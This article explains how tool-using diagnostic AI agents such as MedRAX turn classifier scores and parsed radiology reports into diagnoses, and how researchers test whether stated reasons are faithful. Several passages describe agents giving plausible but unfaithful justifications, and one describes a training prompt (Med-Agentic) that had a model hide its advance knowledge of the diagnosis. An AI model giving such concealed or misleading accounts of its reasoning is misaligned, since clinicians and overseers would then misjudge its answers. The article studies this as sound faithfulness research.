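# Do diagnostic AI agents' answers reflect their specialist tools? How tool outputs become a diagnosis, and whether the stated reasons track them

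## What is a tool-using diagnostic agent, and what would make its answer faithful?

A tool-using diagnostic agent is a system in which a language model calls medical programs, reads their results and then writes a diagnosis. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. On its own, it answers a medical question in a single pass. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) do not count that as an agent. They included 223 studies of systems that do more, such as feeding intermediate results into later steps or calling outside tools while working.

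*MedRAX* (Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a common reason for building such systems. Good narrow programs for chest X-rays already exist (one scores diseases, another outlines organs), but each runs in isolation. General models that accept images are more flexible, but they invent findings and reason inconsistently. An agent is meant to combine the flexibility of the general model with the reliability of the narrow ones. Most of the evidence so far comes from chest X-rays and related image tasks, according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026).

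### From a request to a diagnosis

MedRAX is an open-source agent for chest X-rays, and its paper shows one exchange step by step. A user uploads an X-ray and asks the system to mark the main disease on it. The language model first writes that it needs a diagnosis before it can mark anything. It then writes a tool call, a short structured instruction that names a disease classifier and the image file. The surrounding software runs the classifier and returns the result, called the tool output, to the model as text. The scores include 95% for effusion (fluid around the lung) and 86% for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The model writes that effusion is the most probable disease and calls a second tool, which finds the place on an image that matches a phrase. That tool returns the four coordinates of a box, and a third tool displays the image. Finally, the model replies that the X-ray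 shows clear signs of pleural effusion.

The trace is the full record of calls, outputs and intermediate text. MedRAX's users see the tool outputs and the replies, but not the model's intermediate text.

No step in this loop computes the diagnosis from the scores. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *EATS*, who built on MedRAX, write the loop as a formula:

C_l, T_l = f(X, C_<l, E_<l; P)

At step l, the model f produces a message C_l and a choice of tools T_l. Its inputs are the case X (image and question), its earlier messages C_<l, the earlier tool outputs E_<l, and standing instructions P. When the model chooses no more tools, its last message is the diagnosis. The tool outputs are therefore one of several inputs, and the formula does not specify how much they affect the diagnosis.

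The diagnosis may come from the image rather than the tools. MedRAX can run on a text-only model, but its standard version uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. This model receives both the X-ray and the classifier's scores, so in the effusion example one can't tell whether the diagnosis came from the 95% score or from the X-ray. Li and colleagues document that MedRAX's standing instructions tell the model to rely on its own visual reasoning, use the tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically.

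MedRAX's developers did not train the model to use its tools, but other developers have trained theirs. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for chest CT scans by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many sequences of actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the agent for the quality of its final report and the coherence of its sequence of tool calls.

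### What a classifier and a report parser return

An image classifier returns one score for each item on a fixed list. MedRAX's classifier comes from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library, and covers 18 findings, including pneumonia. A sample output in *TorchXRayVision* (2021) shows scores for a single image of 0.36 for atelectasis, 0.72 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.90 for infiltration. The scores don't have to add up to one because a patient can have several findings at once.

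It is tempting to read 0.72 as a 72% chance of disease, and that would be a mistake. For each disease the library's developers looked for the raw score t that best separates sick from healthy on held-out images, meaning the score at which the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. They then stretch the scale so that t lands on 0.5:

- f(x) = x / 2t, if the raw score x is at most t
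- f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) / 2(1 − t), if x is above t

With t = 0.1, a raw score of 0.496 becomes 0.72. With t = 0.4, so does a raw score of 0.664. A score of 0.72 means only that the image's raw score is 44% of the way from the cut-off to the top of the scale. The share of patients with such a score who have the disease also depends on how common the disease is where the classifier is used, which the formula doesn't account for. MedRAX doesn't tell the language model any of this. Its tool description presents the scores as predicted probabilities.

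A report parser takes the free text that a radiologist wrote about an image and returns a status for each finding. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes one built from hand-written rules for 14 findings. The parser first searches the summary section of the report for phrases that refer to a finding. It then classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The rule for "cannot exclude" runs before the rule for "exclude", so that "cannot exclude pneumothorax" does not count as a denial. Finally, the parser merges the mentions of each finding. Any positive mention makes the finding present. If there is none, any uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all the mentions are negative, it is absent. A finding with no mention stays blank. In the paper's example, a radiologist describes a pattern that can occur with "an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change"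 and adds that there is no focal consolidation. The parser marks pneumonia as uncertain and consolidation as absent, and leaves atelectasis blank.

A blank label is easy to confuse with an absent finding, and the difference matters because radiologists often leave negative findings unstated (*CLEAR*, 2025). A blank can also be a parser error. *CheXbert* (2020), which presents a later parser, cites a report that says the heart is mildly enlarged. The CheXpert rules left that finding blank because they matched "the heart" or "heart size" but not "heart" alone.

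Irvin and colleagues compared their parser's labels with those of two radiologists on 1,000 reports, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The parser scored 0.992 at spotting mentions of pneumonia but only 0.750 at recognising when pneumonia was reported as absent, the second-lowest of the 13 negation scores.

### A patient with fever and cough

In an invented example, a patient with fever and a cough has a chest X-ray. A classifier returns 0.72 for pneumonia. A radiologist has also written a report on the same X-ray, and a report parser marks pneumonia as absent. The agent runs on a vision-language model, so it has the image too. The agent must give a diagnosis and its reasons.

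The two results conflict, but both tools may have worked properly. Irvin and colleagues included pneumonia in their list even though it is "a clinical diagnosis", meaning that it rests on more than the image. A radiologist may see nothing that amounts to pneumonia in an image that a classifier scores somewhat above its cut-off. The two sources are also related, because the classifier's training data include the CheXpert collection, whose labels came from running the parser over radiologists' reports. The 0.72 is therefore partly a prediction of what a parser would find in a report on this image, and here the actual report is available.

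An agent should weigh 0.72 against "absent" by calculating from the tools' error rates. Whatever it concludes, its answer can be judged on four separate criteria. Accurate reporting means the answer states what the tool returned, without alteration or invention. Dependence means a different tool output would have changed the answer. Disclosure means the written justification names what actually influenced the answer. Correctness means the diagnosis is true of the patient.

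Suppose the patient does have pneumonia. The table lists five answers the agent might write and what caused each one, which a reader could not see from the answer alone.

| The agent's answer | What moved it | Accurate reporting | Dependence on a tool | Disclosure | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia. The classifier scored it at 0.72." | The image; any score would have led to the same answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
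| "No pneumonia. The report marks it absent, which outweighs the classifier's 0.72." | The parsed report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Pneumonia. The classifier scored it at 0.92." | The classifier's score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Pneumonia, because of an opacity on the image. The classifier's 0.72 agrees." | The image | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Pneumonia, because of an opacity on the image. The classifier's 0.72 agrees." | The classifier's score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

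The first answer gives the right diagnosis and cites a real number, but the number had nothing to do with the diagnosis. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on models that explain their answers about images, makes the general point that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. The second answer is wrong, but it is more useful to a clinician because it shows exactly which judgement to dispute.

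The last two answers have the same wording but different causes, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text. Distinguishing them requires changing the classifier's score, running the agent again and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

A tool's output can be highly relevant and still wrong, so depending on it does not in itself make an answer better. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) gives the example of a mismeasured optic nerve in glaucoma screening. An agent is right to set aside a bad score. The first answer is at fault because it credits the classifier with a decision the classifier did not influence.

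That is close to what researchers usually mean by "faithful". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. Roschewitz and colleagues tested their CT agent against this definition by adding a hint about a disease to the request. Where the hint changed a finding, they counted the result as faithful only if the report or the trace acknowledged the influence. Of the four properties, faithfulness corresponds to disclosure, which must correctly describe the answer's dependence. Accurate reporting is a weaker requirement, and an agent can meet it fully while failing at disclosure. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies. An answer that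 names the main cause and omits a minor one is more faithful than one that names the wrong cause.

### What a clinician can check by reading

A clinician who reads the agent's reasons alongside the tool outputs can catch the agent reporting 0.92 when the tool returned 0.72. The clinician can also check whether the answer is correct, for example by looking at the image again or following the course of the illness. But they cannot see whether the answer depended on the tool outputs, or whether the stated reasons disclose what it depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. When asked to rate faithfulness, people rate plausibility instead.

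Giving the task to a language model doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, though in their system the model judges its own traces. Two of the judge's five criteria are about how the agent used each tool. It gives full marks for "citation fidelity" when the reasoning includes specific values from the tool's output, and for "answer consistency" when the output supports the reasoning behind the answer. The first answer in the table would get full marks on both. The scores may still be good enough for Li and colleagues' purpose, which is to learn which tools help with which questions.

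Unfaithful reasons can do harm when a clinician acts on them. Suppose she knows that this classifier does badly on X-rays taken at the bedside, and the patient's X-ray was taken there. She would discount the diagnosis in the first answer, although the classifier played no part in it. She would trust the diagnosis in the fifth answer too much, because she would count the opacity and the score as two observations in agreement, when the score alone produced the diagnosis and the opacity may add no evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and their example is a judge who relies on a program's stated reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

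Reasons can help people catch mistakes even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with those highlights than without them, though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. But the benefit lasts only as long as good-looking reasons accompany right answers, and users couldn't tell from the reasons alone when that had stopped.

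Reasons of this kind exist, at least in training data. Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026), in *Med-Agentic*, print the instructions they gave a language model for writing example justifications that a diagnostic model would learn from. The writing model received the correct diagnosis, the original image and a log of tool results. It was told to justify the diagnosis in about 40 words, make the reasoning appear to come only from the log, and conceal that it had the diagnosis in advance. The resulting text cites the log accurately but hides that the supplied diagnosis determined the conclusion. This text is training material, not the output of a deployed agent, and the trained model calls no external tools. In a control where the writing model never learned the diagnosis, the trained model's accuracy on familiar kinds of data fell only from 69.7% to 67.2%, so most of what it learned did not depend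 on the writing model knowing the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues add that this does not show the trained model's reasoning to be causally faithful.

There is little direct evidence on faithfulness in medicine. Researchers cannot directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so they use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the instruments for scoring clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the least well covered of their six dimensions. They found only one clinical study that tested it by causal ablation, which means removing something and observing the effect on the answer, and that study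 used multiple-choice questions.

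## How does an agent combine a classifier's scores and a parsed report into one diagnosis?

In most diagnostic agents, software adds each tool's result to the text that the language model reads, and the model generates a diagnosis from that text, with no separate step for combining the results. How much a classifier score of 0.72 for a finding counts against an "absent" label for it in the parsed report depends on what the model learned in training, not on a written rule.

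### Choosing and running the tools

To add a tool to MedRAX, a developer writes a short definition of what the tool does, what input it needs and what it returns. The language model chooses among tools by reading these definitions, without further training. Fallahpour and colleagues supply the disease classifier, two models that answer free-form questions about an X-ray, and two that outline organs or abnormal regions. Other tools locate the part of an image that a phrase describes, write reports, generate synthetic X-rays, read files and draw figures.

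None of these is a report parser. In the pneumonia case, a developer would have to add one, or the user could paste the radiologist's report into the request. The report-writing tool can't replace one because it generates its report from the same image the classifier scores.

In Fallahpour and colleagues' pseudocode for the loop, the software stores the model's reasoning alongside each tool's result, and both feed into later steps. The loop ends when the model writes its answer or asks the user a question, or when time runs out. Because the model decides when it has enough information to answer, it could answer after running the classifier without ever running the parser.

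*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer-care agent that runs on GPT-4 and chooses tools in a similar way. Three of its tools check microscope images of tumour tissue, two for mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF and one for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Each returns a yes-or-no prediction and a probability. The agent can also outline a tumour on a scan, do arithmetic, search the web and query a database of cancer mutations. A second stage always searches about 6,800 medical documents, and GPT-4 writes its answer from the patient's description, the tool outputs and the passages found.

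Tool choice is a separate source of error, because a diagnosis can't use the output of a tool the agent never ran. Ferber and colleagues tested their agent on 20 fictional patients. It completed 56 of the 64 required tool calls and omitted the other eight. Two open models from 2023 and 2024, Llama-3 and Mixtral, completed only 39.1% and 7.8% of the required calls, often because they left out inputs or supplied invalid ones.

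### Turning scores into text

A classifier produces a list of numbers, and developers have to decide how to present it to a language model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ChatCAD*, an early system of this kind for chest X-rays, tried three formats:

- The first listed each disease with its score and explained that a higher score means a higher possibility of illness. The language model usually repeated all the numbers in its report, which radiologists seldom do.
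- The second replaced each score with a grade: "No sign" below 0.2, "Small possibility" from 0.2, "Likely" from 0.5 and "Definitely" from 0.9.
- The third named only the diseases that scored above 0.5, or gave "No Finding" if there were none.

Every format except the first discards information. In the second, scores of 0.51, 0.72 and 0.89 all become "Likely", while 0.49 becomes "Small possibility". In the third, the language model receives only the name of the disease, without its score.

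Developers still differ in how they pass a classifier's output to the agent. MedRAX passes on all 18 scores as numbers. *MedChat* (2025), a system for glaucoma, converts the classifier's probability into one of four verbal grades. In *EviAgent* (2026), which writes radiology reports, the classifier passes on a list of detected diseases, and the agent plans all its later steps around that list.

*MAGDA* (Bani-Harouni, Navab and Keicher, 2024) converts each score to a single word. A language model takes the visual signs of a disease from a guideline and sends each one to a second model, which scores how well the phrase fits the X-ray. The software labels signs that score above 0.55 "Positive" and the rest "Negative". The language model reads the labeled list and decides whether the patient has the disease.

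### Where the results are combined

*STRIVE* (2026) describes a system whose prompt is similar to the one in the pneumonia case. For each of 14 findings on a chest X-ray, the prompt lists three classifier probabilities and four parser results. Each parser result codes the text of one vision-language model as 1 (present), 0.5 (uncertain) or 0 (absent). The language model must "integrate the seven expert reads" and mark the finding as present, uncertain or absent. The prompt also states that the experts disagree and that each is more reliable for some findings than others.

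The instruction to "integrate" the tool outputs doesn't specify how to combine them. A majority vote or a weighted average would satisfy it, and the model may do something close to one of these for one patient and something else for the next.

A language model generates its answer in small pieces, calculating at each step which continuation is likely given all the preceding text. In the pneumonia case, the 0.72, the word "absent", the fever and the standing instructions all enter that calculation, along with the X-ray if the model accepts images. The weight given to the classifier's score is spread across the model's parameters, where neither the developer nor the clinician can read it. Further training can change how much each tool's output influences the answer, but it doesn't make that influence any easier to read.

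Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue for letting a language model weigh the visual signs. They compare MAGDA with Xplainer, an earlier method that looks for similar signs and averages their probabilities, and object that averaging ignores how the signs depend on one another. In their example, the signs of an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, around the heart) conflict, and the language model gives more weight to the more relevant ones.

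MAGDA scored only slightly higher than averaging. On the CheXpert test images, with all findings pooled, its F1 score was 46.2 out of 100, against 45.3 for averaging. Before the final step, in which the language model reviews its diagnoses together, MAGDA only matched averaging at 45.3, though it scored 46.9 at that stage with GPT-4 in place of Mixtral. Without the guidelines, the complete system scored 42.9, below averaging. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighing, because MAGDA also converts each probability to "Positive" or "Negative" before passing it to the language model. Still, the results give little reason to think that a language model's judgement is far better than a crude formula.

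ChatCAD's results are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave the language model a draft from a report-writing program, along with the classifier's findings, and asked it to revise the draft. On 300 X-rays, the average F1 score rose from 0.441 for the report-writing program to 0.605 with ChatGPT. The revised reports caught many more findings (recall rose from 0.382 to 0.726), but the findings they reported were somewhat less often correct (precision fell from 0.616 to 0.549). For atelectasis, they caught 98% of cases, but more than half of the reports that mentioned it were wrong about it. Because Wang and colleagues did not report the classifier's score on its own, we can't tell whether the language model weighed the draft against the classifier's findings or just copied those findings into the report.

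### What MedRAX's benchmark results can show

Fallahpour and colleagues built ChestAgentBench to test agents on harder questions than those in earlier collections. It has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with six options each, based on 675 patient cases from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed radiology database. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the case descriptions, and the researchers removed those with missing information or unsupported answers. The questions cover seven skills, including detecting a finding, locating it and making a diagnosis.

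MedRAX, running on GPT-4o, answered 63.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.4% for GPT-4o without the tools and about 17% for guessing. The gap between MedRAX and GPT-4o alone was wider on the diagnosis questions, at 62.5% against 52.6%. Newer systems have passed MedRAX. *X-Ragent* (2026) reports a trained agent that scores 8.6 points above the best earlier result.

A gap of 6.7 points means MedRAX and GPT-4o gave different answers to at least 6.7% of the questions, or about 168. The real number is probably higher, because tools can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the gain may come from working in steps rather than from what the tools returned. Accuracy also can't show which tool an answer relied on.

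Results on a second benchmark, CheXbench, show how hard it is for an agent to weigh its tools' outputs. MedRAX beat GPT-4o overall, 68.1% to 63.5%, but scored lower on one set of image questions, 82.9% to 85.4%. On a set that requires fine distinctions between findings, MedRAX scored 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. CheXagent, a model that MedRAX can call as a tool, scored 59.0% on that set by itself but only 39.5% on ChestAgentBench. Always deferring to CheXagent would therefore have raised MedRAX's score on the fine distinctions but lowered it sharply on ChestAgentBench.

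Fallahpour and colleagues give one example in which MedRAX correctly resolved a conflict between its tools. GPT-4o alone identified a tube on an X-ray as a breathing tube. MedRAX correctly identified it as a chest tube, using the report writer and a question-answering model, although another question-answering model disagreed. A majority vote or simply trusting the report writer would have produced the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that MedRAX sometimes struggles with contradictory outputs, especially on subtle patterns, and that it has no robust way of measuring uncertainty. *CXRAgent* (2025) describes a way to handle such conflicts by adding a separate step that checks tool outputs against evidence.

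### What the oncology agent's evaluation found

Four clinicians with oncology expertise graded the answers of Ferber and colleagues' agent. The agent supplied 95 of the 109 items (87.2%) that experts expected. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3%, but it had neither the tools nor the medical documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

Of the 245 statements in the agent's answers, the clinicians judged 223 (91.0%) correct, 16 wrong and six potentially harmful. The paper's abstract gives this as correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases, but the figure is a percentage of statements, and there were only 20 cases. Of the 257 citations, the clinicians found that 194 (75.5%) supported the statement they accompanied, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it. These citations refer to medical documents such as guidelines, so the 75.5% doesn't measure whether the agent represented its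 tools' results correctly.

The agent combines some results by an explicit rule. For one patient, it outlined a tumour on two scans from different dates, used the calculator to divide the later area by the earlier one, and found that the tumour's area had grown by a factor of 2.14. Anyone reading the trace can repeat the division and see how a different area would change the ratio.

The agent had no such calculation for two patients whose descriptions contradicted the mutation classifiers. It sensibly pointed out the inconsistency, recommended further genetic testing and outlined treatment options, but it did not estimate how likely the mutation was given both sources. The researchers had prompted the tool use by hand in these two cases.

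Agents have difficulty combining results even when the tools are perfect. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) tested agents with simulated tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of regular tasks but only 32.7% of the hardest. Agents often chose good tools and obtained the right intermediate results, then failed to identify which result answered the question or to combine the results into a coherent response.

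### The rule an ideal reader would use

The pneumonia case has a standard solution if we know how common the disease is and how often each source is wrong. All figures in this example are invented.

Suppose 20% of patients with this fever and cough have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are then 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Each new result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that result is among patients with pneumonia than among those without it.

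Suppose the classifier scores above its cut-off in 80% of patients with pneumonia (a sensitivity of 0.80) and below it in 80% of patients without (a specificity of 0.80). A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Suppose the parsed report has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. It marks pneumonia as absent in 30% of patients who have it and 90% of those who don't, so "absent" has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.90 = 1/3. Together:

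odds = 0.25 × 4 × 1/3 = 1/3

Odds of 1/3 are a probability of 25%.

| Evidence used | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough only | 0.25 | 20% |
| With the classifier's positive result | 1 | 50% |
| With the report's "absent" | 1/12 | About 8% |
| With both | 1/3 | 25% |

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 200 have pneumonia, and 48 of them have both a positive classifier result and a report marked "absent". Among the 800 without pneumonia, 144 have the same pair of results. So 48 of the 192 patients with this pair, or 25%, have pneumonia.

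The two results nearly cancel out, leaving the patient only slightly more likely to have pneumonia than before the X-ray. An agent that writes "pneumonia" because of the classifier, or "no pneumonia" because of the report, hides how uncertain the case is. If half of such patients had pneumonia, the same two results would give a 57% probability of pneumonia, and it would become the more likely diagnosis.

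An agent with a calculator could do this sum if it had the starting probability and both sources' error rates, but MedRAX's description of its classifier includes no error rates. Zheng and colleagues do include a performance figure in their simulated tool descriptions, so that agents can choose the most accurate tool.

### What breaks the rule

An agent that treats a score of 0.72 as a 72% chance of pneumonia would start with odds of 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. The report would reduce the odds to about 0.86, giving a probability of 46% instead of 25%. Treating the score this way would be justified only if the classifier were calibrated, meaning that about 72% of patients with a score of 0.72 had the disease. The rescaling in *TorchXRayVision* only places the cut-off at 0.5, which does not ensure calibration.

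Even the cut-off may be wrong for a new hospital. The library's developers set it using held-out images from the collections they trained on. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020), the study that introduced the library's classifiers, notes that the best cut-off differs between collections. The study avoided this problem by adjusting each model to the data it was being tested on. A hospital could do the same only if it had its own X-rays with known diagnoses. Without them, a score of 0.72 might fall below the cut-off that suits the hospital's patients, and the likelihood ratio of 4 would not apply.

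The ratio of 4 is an average over all positive results. A score just above the cut-off is usually weaker evidence than one near 1, but an agent that receives only "Positive" or the name of the disease, without the score, has to treat them alike.

The easiest mistake with the report is to treat "not mentioned" as "absent". TorchXRayVision's datasets have a separate value for "no information", but the scale in the STRIVE prompt only has values for present, uncertain and absent. Suppose the radiologist's report doesn't mention pneumonia and the software records a 0 (absent). The agent would lower the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 25%, as if the radiologist had written that it was absent. The omission may still be weak evidence against pneumonia, but its likelihood ratio would be closer to 1 than to 1/3.

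The parser can also misread a report that mentions pneumonia. The report's sensitivity and specificity must therefore account for errors by both the radiologist and the parser. If the parser sometimes marks pneumonia as absent when the radiologist reported it, "absent" becomes more common among patients who have the disease and is weaker evidence against it. This is a concern with the CheXpert parser, which was much worse at recognising denials of pneumonia than mentions of it.

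The agent also needs the report's date, because an accurate report from last week can be of little use in diagnosing a patient who fell ill yesterday. A list of findings marked present or absent has no date unless the developer adds one. Ferber and colleagues' agent could put a patient's scans in chronological order because the image file names contained dates.

The classifier and the report may make the same mistakes, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Multiplying their likelihood ratios assumes that their errors are independent. Among patients with pneumonia, a miss by the classifier must not make a miss in the report more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among patients without it. That is doubtful if the classifier learned from reports. MedRAX's classifier learned partly from the NIH chest X-ray collection, whose labels come from language processing of radiology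 reports, according to a Google demonstration page for its own X-ray software. If radiologists tend to overlook faint pneumonia, those images enter the training data without a pneumonia label, and the classifier may learn to overlook it too. A parser's misreadings of reports also enter the training data as wrong labels.

In the invented example, if errors were independent, the classifier and the report would both miss 12 of the 200 patients with pneumonia and both raise a false alarm for 16 of the 800 without it. Suppose instead that they share 30 misses and 60 false alarms, while each source's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

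| Results | Errors | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive, report "absent" | Independent | 48 | 144 | 25% |
| Classifier positive, report "absent" | Shared | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Both positive | Independent | 112 | 16 | 88% |
| Both positive | Shared | 130 | 60 | 68% |

When the classifier and the report conflict, the probability of pneumonia hardly changes in this example, though other patterns of shared error could move it further in either direction. Agreement between them becomes much weaker evidence. An agent that assumed their errors were independent would be 88% sure of pneumonia when it should be 68% sure.

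MedRAX's language model has many chances to mistake overlapping evidence for independent evidence. The classifier's training data include the CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest collections. The report-writing model was also trained on CheXpert, and the phrase-finding model was trained partly on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. All of these tools examine the same X-ray, which the language model also sees in the standard version. When several of them report pneumonia, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

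## How can one test whether an answer depended on a tool's output?

Researchers test whether an answer depended on a tool's output by changing the output, running the agent again and comparing the answers. Counting how often the agent agrees with the tool is easier but gives only weak evidence of dependence, because two sources that are usually right will usually agree even if neither influences the other.

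Suppose a classifier answers a yes/no question correctly for 90% of patients, and an agent that never reads the classifier's result is also right for 90%, with errors independent of the classifier's. Both are right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and both are wrong for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. When both are wrong on a yes/no question, they give the same answer, so the agent and the classifier agree on 82% of patients even though the agent's answers don't depend on the classifier's.

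In practice, the agent and the classifier would probably agree more often, because they examine the same X-ray and are likely to share some mistakes. If both are wrong for a share e of patients, they agree on 80% + 2e of patients. An agreement rate of 91% could therefore come from an agent that ignores the classifier but shares a little over half of its errors (e = 5.5%), or from one that copies the classifier for half the patients and judges the rest independently.

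### What five tests can show

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the text | Compare the answer and its reasons with the tool output | Accurate reporting, but not dependence |
| Removing the output | Delete or blank the output and run the agent again | Whether the answer needed the output, unless another source supplied the same information |
| Falsifying the output | Replace it with a wrong one | Whether a wrong output changes the answer |
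| Swapping the output | Replace it with another patient's real output | Dependence on the content, without artificial-looking values |
| Planting a hint | Add a hint to the request and read the reasons when the answer changes | Disclosure of the hint's influence, but not dependence on a tool |

An agent's written reasoning can be scored without running the agent a second time. On Li and colleagues' scale for citation fidelity, reasoning that never mentions a tool output scores 0, reasoning that mentions the tool but dismisses it scores −0.5, and reasoning that misreports the output scores −1. A score of 0 doesn't show that the agent ignored the tool, because an agent that copied its diagnosis from the classifier without saying so would also score 0.

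Text scoring is more informative when the tool returns something the model would not otherwise write. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) has 750 such tasks in medicine and four other fields. Each simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorised, so a model that writes the returned value is unlikely to have done so by chance. For 17 of the 19 models tested, the model called the tool but failed to use its result in fewer than 6% of tasks. However, these are lookup tasks, with no X-ray for the model to interpret itself.

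*Removal* works best when the output has no substitute. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), researchers rebuilt each patient's final chart without one source of evidence and scored the diagnosis again. Among the 303 patients who had a CT report, accuracy fell by 24.4 points without it. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, accuracy fell by 54.1 points without lipase and amylase, two enzymes measured in the blood, and did not change when any other source was missing. Across all the diseases, removing routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

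A small drop doesn't prove that the agent ignored the source. If a classifier and a report-writing tool both point to pneumonia, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so researchers would also have to remove both together.

Some removal tests hide part of the image instead of a tool's result. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a chest X-ray agent that calls a scoring tool and takes a weighted average of the returned score and its own probability. When they masked the region the agent had used as evidence, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth; lower is better) worsened by 0.029. This is small compared with the agent's overall Brier score of about 0.40, and masking can also disturb a model just by making the image look strange. Masking a region of the same size elsewhere would separate that disturbance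 from the effect of losing the evidence.

Two rates describe the result of a *falsification* test:

- adoption rate = (cases in which the final answer contains the falsified output) / (cases in which the agent received a falsified output)
- override rate = (cases in which a correct answer became wrong after the falsified output) / (cases in which the answer was correct beforehand and the agent received a falsified output)

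The adoption rate and the override rate can differ a lot. Suppose researchers falsify a yes/no result for 100 patients, and the agent alone is right for 80 of them. With the falsified results, it gets 30 of those 80 wrong and is still wrong for the other 20. The adoption rate is 50/100, or 50%, but the override rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. The adoption rate is higher because it includes the 20 patients the agent already had wrong.

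The requirement that the agent received the output matters because agents choose which tools to call. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) measured an override rate, which they call the "commission-error rate". They found that one model looked more resistant than it was because it often did not call the falsified tool. They also recorded each agent's first answer once and reused it in every condition, so that random variation in that answer would not be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

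An agent may dismiss a falsified value because it looks odd. *Swapping* in another patient's output avoids this, but the new output often supports the same answer. In the invented pneumonia example, 32% of patients score above the classifier's cut-off, so a random swap moves a patient's score across it only 44% of the time (2 × 0.32 × 0.68). Even an agent that followed the classifier completely would therefore change its answer for only 44% of patients.

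*Hints*, like those Roschewitz and colleagues gave their CT agent, test disclosure instead.

### An audit of visual tool use

A detailed test of dependence comes from outside medicine. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering a question about it. The enlarged crop is the tool output. They describe the process as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what, with five variables: the image I, the question Q, the tool calls T, the tool outputs O and the answer Y. An answer can arise by three routes:

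- (I, Q) → Y: the model answers from the whole image.
- T → O → Y: the model requests a crop, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
- T → Y: making the request affects the answer, whatever comes back. For example, asking to zoom in may make the model more confident in what it already believed.

Only the route through O makes the answer depend on the tool's output. A diagnostic agent could take the last route too. Writing a request to check for pneumonia might make it more inclined to diagnose pneumonia, whatever the classifier returned.

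Wang and colleagues intervened at three levels, using six open models and five collections of questions about fine detail. The table shows accuracy on one of these collections, V*, which has 191 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer | Calls per question, real → random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – | 1.0 → 1.0 |
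| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 1.1 → 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% | 2.1 → 9.1 |

The policy-level intervention turns the tool on or off for the whole run. On V*, tools raised accuracy by 0 to 6.9 points. On the other collections, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 21.3. Like the comparison of MedRAX with GPT-4o alone, this intervention doesn't separate the effect of the tool's output from the effect of calling the tool.

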